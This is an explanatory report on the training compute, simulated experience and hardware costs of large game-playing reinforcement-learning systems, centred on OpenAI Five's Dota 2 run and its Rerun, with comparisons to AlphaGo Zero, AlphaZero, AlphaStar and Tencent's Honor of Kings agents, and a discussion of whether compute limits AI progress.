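# Compute and data requirements of large-scale game-playing reinforcement learning, and whether they limit AI progress

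## How game-playing reinforcement learning uses compute and experience

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results and making the well-scored actions more likely. Researchers have long tested RL on games because games have fixed rules, a clear winner and strong human players to compare against. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, beat a world champion at the board game Go. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, a program from the company OpenAI, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. OpenAI Five alone trained on about 45,000 years of simulated play. Whether requirements of this size limit RL, or AI more widely, depends partly on how the training works and on what people count when they state those requirements.

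### The training loop

The core of such a program is its policy, a neural network that takes in the agent's observations and outputs its next action. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI Five had about 159 million of them. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that trained it, which is a good guide to how such systems are generally laid out.

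The loop starts with the simulator, a software copy of the game that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second and the agent acts on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute game has about 20,000 steps. At each step the simulator sends an observation, about 16,000 values describing the visible game, to a pool of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. These GPUs run the policy on about 60 observations at a time and return the chosen actions. The resulting stretches of play, or rollouts, then go to another pool of GPUs, the optimizers. Each optimizer uses the play and its scores to compute a gradient, the direction to shift every parameter so that well-scored actions become more likely. The optimizers average their gradients and update the policy. After every 32 updates they publish the new parameters, which the action-choosing GPUs fetch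 and use as play continues.

Rollouts go stale quickly because the policy keeps changing. Early in the project, the team waited for whole games to finish before training on them. By then the data could be several hours old, and gradients from it were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the simulators sent data after about 34 seconds of game time. The team aimed to use each piece roughly once, so an agent trained this way needs a constant supply of new play.

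Self-play supplies training games by having the agent play against copies of itself. Because these opponents improve along with the agent, nobody has to adjust the difficulty. OpenAI Five played its current version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. The older versions guard against what the team called strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat its latest self and forgets how to play against other opponents. The system gave each past version a quality score and lowered it when the current agent won, so outdated versions were gradually used less often. OpenAI (2018) reported that the program started from random parameters and used no records of human games. Its heroes wandered aimlessly at first, but after several days of training they consistently followed basic human strategies.

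A program that learns from human games can run out of them, but self-play can always generate more by using CPU time to run the simulator and GPU time to choose the moves. The compute required differs greatly between games. According to OpenAI, advancing Dota 2's logic by one tick took milliseconds, while chess or Go engines needed nanoseconds. Compute can be turned into experience this way only where a simulator exists. When OpenAI (2019) announced the win over the world champions, it acknowledged that the massive experience its methods needed "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". It thought the limitation might be less severe than it sounds, because the same training system had taught a robotic hand to turn a block entirely in simulation, and the skill carried over to the physical hand.

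### Counting compute and experience

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines as one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (roughly, numbers with a decimal point). Training runs involve so many FLOP that researchers often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) defines as 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The petaflop/s-day measures an amount of arithmetic, not time, so a machine that performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second completes one in a tenth of a day.

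Most published compute totals are estimates. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of training runs, used two methods. The first multiplies the number of operations needed to run the network on one example (the forward pass) by three, because computing the gradient (the backward pass) takes about twice as much work, and then by the number of examples processed. The second multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the days of training and the fraction of the rated speed they are assumed to have achieved, usually a third. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained for five to six days on two GPUs, the methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The two methods do not always agree that closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

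Simulated experience is the total game time played in training, measured in years, frames or steps. At OpenAI Five's 7.5 steps a second, a year of Dota 2 is about 237 million steps. "Frame" can mean either a frame of the game or an observation on which the agent acts, and in Dota 2 the two counts differ by a factor of four. Wall-clock time is the calendar time that training takes. Running many simulators at once makes simulated experience much longer than wall-clock time, which is how OpenAI Five fitted 45,000 years of play into ten months.

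A short identity connects compute with experience. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, write it as

C = M × D

where C is the total training compute, M the compute spent on each frame and D the number of frames, a frame here being one observation by the agent. Take an invented agent whose policy costs 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per frame to train and which plays 10<sup>10</sup> frames. Its training compute is 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or about 0.12 petaflop/s-days. If the agent acts ten times a second, it has played for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, nearly 32 years. A thousand simulators running at normal speed would get through that in under twelve days. A network that costs twice as much per frame would double the bill, or, on the same budget, would have to make do with half the experience. How best to split a budget between M and D is one of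 the things that scaling laws, fitted formulas relating performance to compute, try to predict.

Zheng and colleagues apply the identity to agents that act directly from the policy, and note that it may need further terms for agents that also plan ahead. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations before each move, so for such programs the network's size understates the compute used per move. Reusing data also complicates D, because training on an observation twice takes twice the compute even though the agent encountered it only once in play.

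Published totals may also cover only part of the training loop. Berner and colleagues' figure for OpenAI Five includes only the optimizers' computation, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. The GPUs used to choose moves and the CPUs used to run the games each accounted for about another 30%, and overheads made up the remaining 10%. Such a FLOP total is useful for comparing training runs but is a poor measure of a project's cost.

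### Why more machines save time but not compute

Doubling the number of simulators and optimizers lets a training run produce and process twice as many rollouts per hour. At best, this halves the training time and leaves total compute unchanged. The speedup is limited because updates must happen one after another, each starting from the parameters produced by the last. Extra machines can therefore only enlarge the batch, the set of examples used for each update, which makes each update more accurate.

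McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how far this helps. A gradient from a small batch is mostly noise, and averaging over more examples improves it almost in proportion. Once the batch is large enough for the noise to have largely averaged out, doubling it again barely changes the gradient and wastes most of the added work. With S for the number of updates needed to reach a given skill, E for the number of examples processed, and S<sub>min</sub> and E<sub>min</sub> for the lowest possible values of each, they found that

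(S/S<sub>min</sub> − 1) × (E/E<sub>min</sub> − 1) = 1

The number of updates, S, determines wall-clock time, and the number of examples processed, E, determines compute. If a laboratory processes only 10% more examples than the minimum, it needs eleven times the minimum number of updates. Processing twice the minimum number of examples reduces this to twice the minimum number of updates, and the batch size at which this happens is called the critical batch size. Above that batch size, each further saving of time takes more and more compute, and adding hardware cannot bring S below its minimum.

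The formula fitted most of their training runs well, including runs on seven Atari games. The useful batch size ranged from about 20 examples for a small image model to millions for Dota 2, which helps to explain why the Dota project could use so many machines at once. In small-scale tests early in training, however, Berner and colleagues found that a batch eight times larger, with about eight times the machines, reached a fixed skill level only about 2.5 times sooner, so the same result took about three times the total compute. They suspected that larger batches would help more later in training, when the game gets harder for the agent, and they had not retuned the other settings for each batch size.

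### Which input is the binding constraint?

Progress in RL depends on compute, data and skilled researchers, and more of any of them would presumably help. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently holds progress back, so more of it would help most. The idea comes from development economics, where Santos and Hani (2023), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, use it to ask whether a country should put education first. They stress that skills are a binding constraint only if they are scarcer than the other things an economy needs to use them. They look for four signs: the scarce input commands a high price, output rises when more of it arrives, firms go out of their way to get around the shortage, and activities that need little of the input do better than those that need a lot.

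A shortage of one input limits progress less when other inputs can replace it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI research in general in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If a clever researcher can replace a hundred experiments with one well-chosen experiment, a shortage of compute slows the work but does not stop it. But extra researchers would only wait for compute if every idea needs a full-sized test. The historical data have not settled which description is closer. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted the same records in two reasonable ways and got opposite answers.

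Compute is the main limit on progress only if the same money achieves more when spent on machines than on people or better simulators. It is not enough that a bigger run produces a stronger player. If compute is the main limit, we would expect teams with unchanged methods to keep improving as their budgets grow, researchers to put much of their effort into saving compute, and work that needs little compute to progress faster than the rest.

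In games with a simulator and self-play, developers can generate more experience by using more compute, so a shortage of data is a shortage of compute. Data becomes a separate constraint where no good simulator exists. If this constraint limits progress, progress should be concentrated in areas with fast simulators and automatic scoring, and should speed up in other areas once someone builds them. Whether data is a separate constraint for language models is an open question. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides, and Forethought, a group that writes about the effects of advanced AI, argues that RL can already produce data of better than human quality.

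If talent is the main limit on progress, new ideas should help where extra machines do not, and reaching the same playing strength should take much less compute as ideas accumulate. The Dota project provides a small example. OpenAI found that an early one-against-one version trained about ten times more slowly when it was rewarded only for winning or losing, without the hand-picked rewards for things like kills. Those rewards had let a few people's knowledge of the game substitute for a lot of compute. But the effects of talent and compute are hard to separate, because using thousands of machines well also takes skill. OpenAI described achieving and using that scale as the bulk of its research effort.

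### Three claims about expense

People tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a particular training run was expensive, that expense limits RL as a field, and that it limits AI progress as a whole.

Records of chips, days and dollars are enough to show that a run was expensive, but they only describe what was spent to reach a result with one method at one date. The first team to reach a level of play also spends money on approaches that don't work out, and may spend heavily simply because it can.

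Showing that expense limits the field requires knowing what researchers would have achieved with more or less compute. The effect of high costs depends largely on how fast prices fall. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or data. If that reduction is fast, high costs affect who reaches a result first and delay everyone else by a few years, but if it is slow, they can exclude most researchers permanently. The famous runs are also only part of the work that mattered. OpenAI's survey came with a list of important results that used little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. None of the listed results is a game-playing agent, so the list is better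 evidence about AI research in general than about RL.

The claim that compute limits AI progress as a whole has the most prominent figures behind it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) describes AI progress as "dominated by scale" and reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, thanks to more chips in parallel, longer training and better chips. That growth is consistent with compute being the scarce input that companies are paying to expand, but also with compute simply being the easiest input to buy more of. As OpenAI pointed out, compute is also unusually easy to quantify, whereas algorithms and data are difficult to track, so the public record is most complete for the input suspected of limiting progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish some of the missing information, including how fast their algorithms are improving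 and how they divide research spending among people, data and compute.

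## What OpenAI Five consumed

OpenAI Five is the best documented of the large game-playing projects. Its developers described the hardware, the training settings, how they calculated total compute, and the changes they made, with dates. In 2019 they trained a second agent that became stronger than the first with about a fifth of the compute, so the project offers some evidence on how far knowledge can replace compute.

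### The task and the network

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and gathers gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team sees only the parts of the map near its units and buildings.

Berner and colleagues report that a game of Dota takes the agent about 20,000 steps, while chess usually lasts 80 moves and Go 150. At each step the agent chooses from between 8,000 and 80,000 actions, depending on the hero, compared with roughly 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go. OpenAI had expected such a long game to require new algorithms, such as hierarchical RL, which splits a long task into shorter ones. Instead, it used Proximal Policy Optimization, an existing general-purpose RL algorithm, and ran it on far more machines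 than anyone had before.

The team also made the task smaller. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the team removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought the items, chose the order in which heroes learned their abilities and steered the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the players. The scripts drew on what people usually buy for each hero to vary the purchases during training. This was the system's only use of human game data. The agent received the state of the game as numbers instead of pixels, which OpenAI estimated in 2018 would take thousands of GPUs just to draw.

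It is unclear how much more compute the full set of heroes would have needed. In small tests covering only early training, Berner and colleagues found that learning was only about 20% slower with 80 heroes than with 17. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match against the world champions. The small tests may have ended before the difficulty appeared.

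Because so much of the map is hidden, the policy needs memory. The main part of the policy is an LSTM, a type of network layer that carries information from one step to the next. The LSTM has 4,096 units and holds 84% of the policy's roughly 159 million parameters. Five copies of the network with identical parameters play the five heroes, and each copy gets an extra input that identifies its hero.

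### Machines, days and years of play

In June 2018 OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five ran on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores and played 180 years of Dota a day. According to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, the GPUs were Nvidia P100s in Google's cloud. The Register also gave a figure of 900 years a day, which counts each of the five heroes separately.

Training of the agent that eventually beat the world champions began on June 30, 2018, on a larger system. Berner and colleagues divide the system's machines into four pools and give size ranges for three. The table's last column shows Rerun, the second agent.

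| Pool | Work | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator CPUs | Run the games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| Forward-pass GPUs | Choose the actions | 500 to 1,440 | 512 |
| Optimizer GPUs | Compute gradients and update the policy | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| Controller | Stores the latest parameters and the state of the run | size not given | size not given |

The hardware growth after June 2018 was mostly in GPUs. The 128,000 CPU cores used that month were already within the later range, and the amount of play rose only from 180 years a day to an average of 250. Much of the extra hardware supported a bigger network, whose LSTM grew from 1,024 units in the June system to 2,048 when the long run began and 4,096 from late August. In terms of C = M × D, OpenAI increased the compute per frame much faster than the rate at which it collected frames.

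The run ended on April 22, 2019, almost ten months after it began, but included only 180 days of training. Restarts and reverts, in which the team abandoned a change and went back to an earlier version of the agent, account for the difference. OpenAI reported an average of 250 years of play a day, which over 180 days gives the 45,000 years it reported in total.

OpenAI did not publish how many games it ran at once, but its other figures allow an estimate. Playing 250 years of Dota in a day takes 250 × 365, or about 91,000, simultaneous games at normal speed. The simulators ran at about half speed because the team found that this let it fit slightly more than twice as many games on the same machines. That implies roughly 180,000 games at once, or about one for every simulator CPU at the system's peak.

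A similar calculation gives a rough check on the compute total. At 7.5 steps a second, 45,000 years is about 1.07 × 10<sup>13</sup> steps. Training a network on one step takes about six operations per parameter, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, so five copies of a 159-million-parameter network need about 4.8 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per step. The total is then 5.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 590 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues reported 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The estimate is about a quarter lower, which is a small gap for so crude a method. The smaller network used in the first two months should bring the true figure below 590, but the optimizers used some steps more than once, and parts of the network that process the observations run many times per step, both of which raise it. The rough agreement also confirms that the 45,000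 years count each game once and not once per hero.

### What the compute total leaves out

To arrive at 770, Berner and colleagues cut the run into segments, starting a new one at each major change to the agent or the batch size. For each segment they multiplied four numbers and then added up the results:

compute = 32 × iterations × optimizer GPUs × FLOP per update on each GPU

An iteration is the set of 32 updates between one published version of the parameters and the next, and a software tool counted the FLOP in an update. The team put the uncertainty at 5–10%, partly because it is debatable which operations should count; the tool included some that only logged statistics, for example. For OpenAI Five, the team also used a simplified history that skipped some of the crashes and small changes. The total covers training up to April 13, 2019, the day of the match against the world champions.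 It had risen to 820 ± 50 petaflop/s-days when OpenAI switched the agent off nine days later. OpenAI's announcement of the win gave a figure between the two, 800 petaflop/s-days.

These error bars cover only the optimizers, which made up about 30% of the spending. The GPUs that chose the actions cost about as much but did less arithmetic, because choosing an action needs only the forward pass, a third of the work of training on it. Including these GPUs would probably raise the FLOP total by about a third and double the GPU bill. The simulators ran game logic on CPUs, which FLOP counts describe poorly.

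The total also omits small studies, false starts and idle machines. Berner and colleagues point out that AI researchers have traditionally counted only the final training run, because it is much easier to measure. The total may also omit training that the team reverted. If the 180 days cover only the training kept for the final agent, which is the natural reading, then the 770 excludes up to four months of partly wasted machine time.

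The team did not publish a cost in dollars either. Some evidence on prices comes from emails between Microsoft executives, made public in 2026 by the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that under a 2016 deal, OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million of services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. That worked out at $0.24 per GPU-hour, against a list price of $1.15. The executives expected OpenAI to use up a three-year allowance in half the time.

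In June 2017 Musk, then a co-chair of OpenAI, asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, according to GeekWire, which went through the court filings. Altman followed up by email in August, shortly after an OpenAI program had beaten a professional at one-against-one Dota. He wrote that the compute for the five-player game would cost "probably something like $300MM at Azure list prices" and that OpenAI could fund only some of it, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work*. A Microsoft executive calculated that the deal would cost the company about $150 million and called it a non-starter. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI signed a contract with Google.

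The $300 million was a request, and the final run almost certainly cost far less. Running the GPU pools in the table for all 180 days would take about 4.2 million GPU-hours at their smallest sizes and 12.9 million at their largest. At Azure's list price, that is $5 million to $15 million. GPUs made up about 60% of spending, so the whole run would have cost $8 million to $25 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Google may have charged a very different price and the project involved much more than one run. Still, OpenAI was trying hard to get more compute in 2017, which suggests it was short of compute, and it then reached its goal with what looks like a small part of what it had requested.

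### Results against human players

OpenAI tested successive versions of the agent against stronger and stronger teams. OpenAI (2018) gave compute totals for two of the earlier versions, and OpenAI later revised both. The total for the version that lost at The International, the game's main annual tournament, follows from OpenAI's statement that the final agent had eight times more training compute.

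| Date | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 11 | Won two of its first three games against an amateur team, and the same against a semi-professional team |
| August 5, 2018 | 35 | Beat a team of players from the top 0.05%, 2–1 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | about 100 | Lost both games to professionals at The International |
| April 13, 2019 | 770 | Beat OG, the world champions, 2–0 |

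OpenAI Five's one loss on August 5 came in a game where the audience had deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for it. From October 2018 on, it won all twelve games against professional teams that Berner and colleagues list, including the two against OG, which lasted 38 and 21 minutes.

OpenAI credited the turnaround after The International to an eightfold increase in training compute. It had already committed most of the project's machines to a single agent, so it added compute by training that agent for longer. But OpenAI also changed the agent, which makes it hard to attribute all of the improvement to compute. Three days after the agent's last game at the tournament, the team doubled the size of the LSTM, which increased the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. Over the next months, it gave the agent new observations, new items and control of buyback, the option to pay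 gold to revive a dead hero immediately. The larger network used part of the extra compute, since the amount of play grew only from about 10,000 years to 45,000. OpenAI reported that the final agent won 99.9% of games against the August version, but warned that the games used the newest release of Dota, which only the final agent had trained on.

OpenAI let the public play the agent from April 18 to 21, 2019, because two games against one team could not show whether people would find a weakness in it. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, or 99.4%. People had abandoned 3,140 of those games, some straight after choosing heroes, and OpenAI counted these as wins because the agent never quits. Excluding them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. That figure probably understates the agent's strength a little, because players tend to quit when they are losing, though a few will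 have left for technical or personal reasons. The 42 losses came against 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. Both the two-game match and the public games were limited to 17 heroes. The agent reacted in 217 milliseconds on average and could take in all the visible information at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map.

### Surgery: training through changes

During those ten months the task kept changing. Valve, which makes Dota 2, regularly released new versions of the game, and the team kept adding heroes, items and observations that it had left out at the start. The usual response to such a change is to train a new network from scratch, which OpenAI says it did until the summer of 2018. Retraining would have been far too slow for a run that took months and cost millions, so the team developed techniques it called surgery, which let a trained network keep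 its skill when the game or the network's design changed.

The simplest case is adding an observation, such as the time until a certain item next appears. Suppose a layer of the network computes y = Wx, where x is the list of observations and W is a table of parameters. A longer list needs a table with more columns, and Berner and colleagues filled the new columns with zeros. The new observation is multiplied by zero at first, so the layer's output doesn't change and the agent plays as well as before. Training then changes the zeros if the observation is useful.

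Doubling the LSTM was harder. Its units feed back into themselves, so if all the new parameters start at zero, the new units remain identical to each other. Large random values disrupt what the network has already learned. The team therefore used small random values, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's skill.

Some changes affect the game itself, so no choice of parameters can keep everything the same. The team gradually raised the share of training games with these changes from 0% to 100%. When it first gave the agent control of buyback without phasing it in, the agent used it worse than the old script had. The agent then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped. After each operation, the team also ran the system for several hours without changing the parameters so that the optimizers' running statistics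 could settle.

The team carried out more than twenty successful surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many others failed. One successful surgery moved the agent to a new release of Dota eight days before the match with OG. Berner and colleagues estimate that training from scratch after every major change would have taken 40 months instead of ten. They call the comparison naive because the team would have made fewer changes if each had required retraining.

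Surgery also makes OpenAI Five's total of 770 petaflop/s-days harder to interpret. By convention, five months of training count towards the final agent's total if the team then performs surgery, but not if it restarts from scratch, even though it has used the same machines for the same time. Berner and colleagues therefore advise taking the total "with a large grain of salt". Rerun involved no surgery, so this caveat does not apply to it.

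### Rerun and the value of knowing how

On May 18, 2019, a month after the match with OG, the team began a new training run, called Rerun, from random parameters. Rerun used the final versions of the game, network and code from the start, and the team changed only four training settings during the run, on a planned schedule. Training took 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped it.

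Berner and colleagues give two end dates for Rerun, June 12 and July 12. Only the second fits the rest of their account, because they also say the run took two months and record a change of settings on day 42, or June 29. They do not say how many years of play Rerun took, but we can estimate the number from its pace. It completed 54,000 iterations in 42 days, so it would have completed about 70,000 by July 12. With 32 updates per iteration and 983,040 steps per update, that is 2.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> steps, or a little over 9,000 years. Rerun therefore needed about a fifth of the experience that OpenAI Five did, as well as a fifth of the compute.

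Most of the saving probably came from what the team had learned. Rerun used no compute on old versions of the game or on settings that the team had later reverted. The team had also learned what it could leave out. During the original run, it had extended the period over which the agent weighs future rewards to 14 minutes, but Rerun did well with six. In the days before The International, the team had repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, in the hope of a late improvement, but OpenAI Five lost both games there.

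Other differences between the runs contributed. Rerun used batches of about one million steps, while OpenAI Five's went up to three million. Larger batches shorten training but tend to use more compute for the same skill, so OpenAI could perhaps have used less compute in the original run by letting it take longer. Surgery also seems to have limited the original agent's skill, since it levelled off below that of the agent trained from scratch. Finally, Rerun trained entirely on the version of Dota in which the two agents played each other, while OpenAI Five trained on that version only in its last weeks.

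However, comparing total compute understates the saving, because Rerun finished as the better player. The team rated its agents with TrueSkill, a system in which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. The version that beat OG had a rating of 254. Rerun had reached 258 by day 42, after roughly three-quarters of its training, which would put the saving at equal skill nearer to sevenfold. These ratings come from games between programs, and the team's list of matches against strong human players ends with OG, so nobody knows whether Rerun would have beaten professionals more easily than the earlier version did.

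The team's knowledge did not carry over perfectly. One item, the Divine Rapier, falls to the ground when its owner dies, and the enemy can pick it up. The original agent first encountered it late in training and coped. When the team reproduced the run with every item available from the start, the agents' skill began to fall as they started using the Rapier. When the team repeated the experiment without the item, skill kept rising. The order in which items were introduced was unplanned but had apparently mattered, and the team suspected that the original agent had coped because its heroes were already sharing all their rewards when they encountered the Rapier.

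A second team with OpenAI's code and notes could therefore have trained a comparable agent with about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute. OpenAI could not have done so in 2018, because it got much of that knowledge from the original, larger run. Berner and colleagues explain that they lacked the compute to test new settings in separate experiments, so they tried many of them on the main agent and kept whatever worked. The fivefold saving shows that the first success at a task can use far more compute than the method needs. It is weaker evidence that better researchers could have succeeded with less compute, since these researchers relied on the original run to learn much of what made the saving possible.

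## Other landmark game projects and the trend in training compute

OpenAI Five was one of a few game projects that used this much compute. Between 2017 and 2019, DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, and the Chinese company Tencent built agents for Honor of Kings, a mobile game similar to Dota 2. In 2018, OpenAI published a chart of record training runs with game-playing systems at the top. The chart became standard evidence in arguments about whether compute limits AI.

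### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The first AlphaGo imitated human games before it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random play and was given only the rules of Go. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. Like AlphaGo, the program searches ahead before every move, using the network to choose promising lines and evaluate the positions they lead to. Training then adjusts the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search selected. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and produces better moves for the network to learn from.

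*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, to play the training games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Training took 9 hours and 44 million games for chess, 12 hours and 24 million games for shogi, and 34 hours and 21 million games for Go. The chess program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. The Go program won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

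Almost all of AlphaZero's training computation went into playing games. It simulated 800 lines of play before each move, so 21 million games of Go at 150 moves each needed about 2.5 trillion network evaluations. Learning used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions, each requiring about as much arithmetic as three evaluations. Playing therefore took roughly 300 times as much arithmetic as learning. In OpenAI Five, which evaluates its network once per step, learning took more arithmetic than playing.

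That ratio probably explains a large disagreement over AlphaGo Zero's training compute. OpenAI's chart put it at 300,000 times AlexNet's, or about 1,700 petaflop/s-days (1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP). *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a report for Epoch AI, also placed it above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. But Epoch AI's table of models lists it at 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about 230 times less than OpenAI's figure. A total that counted the learning but not the self-play would be too low by about that factor.

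Press coverage made the project's compute use look even smaller. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reported that AlphaGo Zero had only four processing units and played 4.9 million training games in three days, and quoted DeepMind's David Silver as saying that "algorithms matter much more" than data and computation. But the finished program used four TPUs in matches, not in training. The training rate works out to about 19 games a second. AlphaGo Zero took 0.4 seconds a move in training, so a game lasted about a minute, and DeepMind must have been running more than a thousand games at once. The strongest version also trained for 40 days rather than three.

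### AlphaStar and Honor of Kings

StarCraft II hides most of the map from each player, and its strategies can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that only plays itself can go through the cycle without getting better. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how DeepMind addressed this by training a league of twelve agents at the same time. Three were the main agents, one for each of the game's races. The other nine, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, so three-quarters of the training hardware went to the exploiters.

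In a smaller experiment, adding the exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,824. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives their expected score against each other, and a 284-point lead corresponds to about 84%. The league with exploiters also had more agents in training, so part of the gain may have come from the additional compute.

Each of the twelve agents used 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days, 16 to choose actions and 16 to learn. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each. The whole league used 384 TPUs and about 50,000 CPU cores, and played 192,000 matches at once.

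AlphaStar also needed human data, unlike AlphaZero. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, and imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. During RL, the team penalised it for straying too far from human play and rewarded it for following strategies sampled from the recordings. In another small experiment, an agent with no human data reached an Elo of just 149, against 936 for pure imitation and 1,540 for the full method. Vinyals and colleagues explain that random exploration is very unlikely to find, for example, the thousands of steps needed to build air units and then use them well. Self-play could generate unlimited games, but at this budget most would have taught the agent little.

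Tencent used even more CPU cores on a simpler task. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent for the one-against-one version of Honor of Kings, a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game like Dota 2. Training ran on 1,064 GPUs and 600,000 CPU cores, more than three times OpenAI Five's peak core count, and produced about 500 years of play a day for each hero.

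A year later Tencent moved to the full five-against-five game. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an agent that could play 40 heroes, compared with 17 for OpenAI Five. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), the agent won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against top-ranked players, a far larger test than any OpenAI Five faced. The same survey notes that Honor of Kings has a smaller map, fewer skills per hero and shorter games than Dota 2, so Tencent's task was not necessarily harder despite the larger pool of heroes.

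### The projects side by side

The hardware, times and amounts of play in the table are the developers' published figures, except in cells marked as calculated. Only OpenAI published its own FLOP total.

| System | Training hardware | Wall-clock time | Experience | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | GPUs for learning; machines for over 1,000 games at once (calculated) | 3 days; 40 days for the strongest version | 4.9 million games; about 30 million | 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> for the longer run (outside estimate) |
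| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 first-generation and 64 second-generation TPUs | 34 hours | 21 million games | about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> (outside estimate) |
| AlphaStar | 384 third-generation TPUs, about 50,000 CPU cores | 44 days | 13,000 to 27,000 years (calculated) | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> (outside estimate) |
| OpenAI Five | up to 2,976 GPUs and 172,800 CPU cores | 180 days of training over ten months | 45,000 years | 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> (published; optimizers only) |
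| Honor of Kings, one against one | 1,064 GPUs, 600,000 CPU cores | daily figures only | 500 years a day per hero | about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> a day (calculated) |

The outside estimates are rough. AlphaZero's comes from OpenAI, which later calculated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an eighth of the compute. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the same total, assuming 5,000 TPUs ran for 34 hours at a third of their rated 92 trillion operations a second. The eightfold saving is less certain, because in the 2017 matches AlphaZero faced only the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. AlphaZero had also played four times as many training games as that version, with half as much search per move. For AlphaStar, the same chip-based method gives about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, nearly double Epoch's figure. Epoch considers even its most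 confident estimates accurate only to within a factor of three.

Chip counts are a poor way to compare projects because "a TPU" can mean different hardware. AlphaZero used mostly first-generation TPUs, which worked with small integers, so their operations are not strictly FLOP. AlphaStar used third-generation TPUs with eight cores each. Tencent and OpenAI relied heavily on CPUs because a video game takes a lot of computation to simulate, while a Go board takes almost none.

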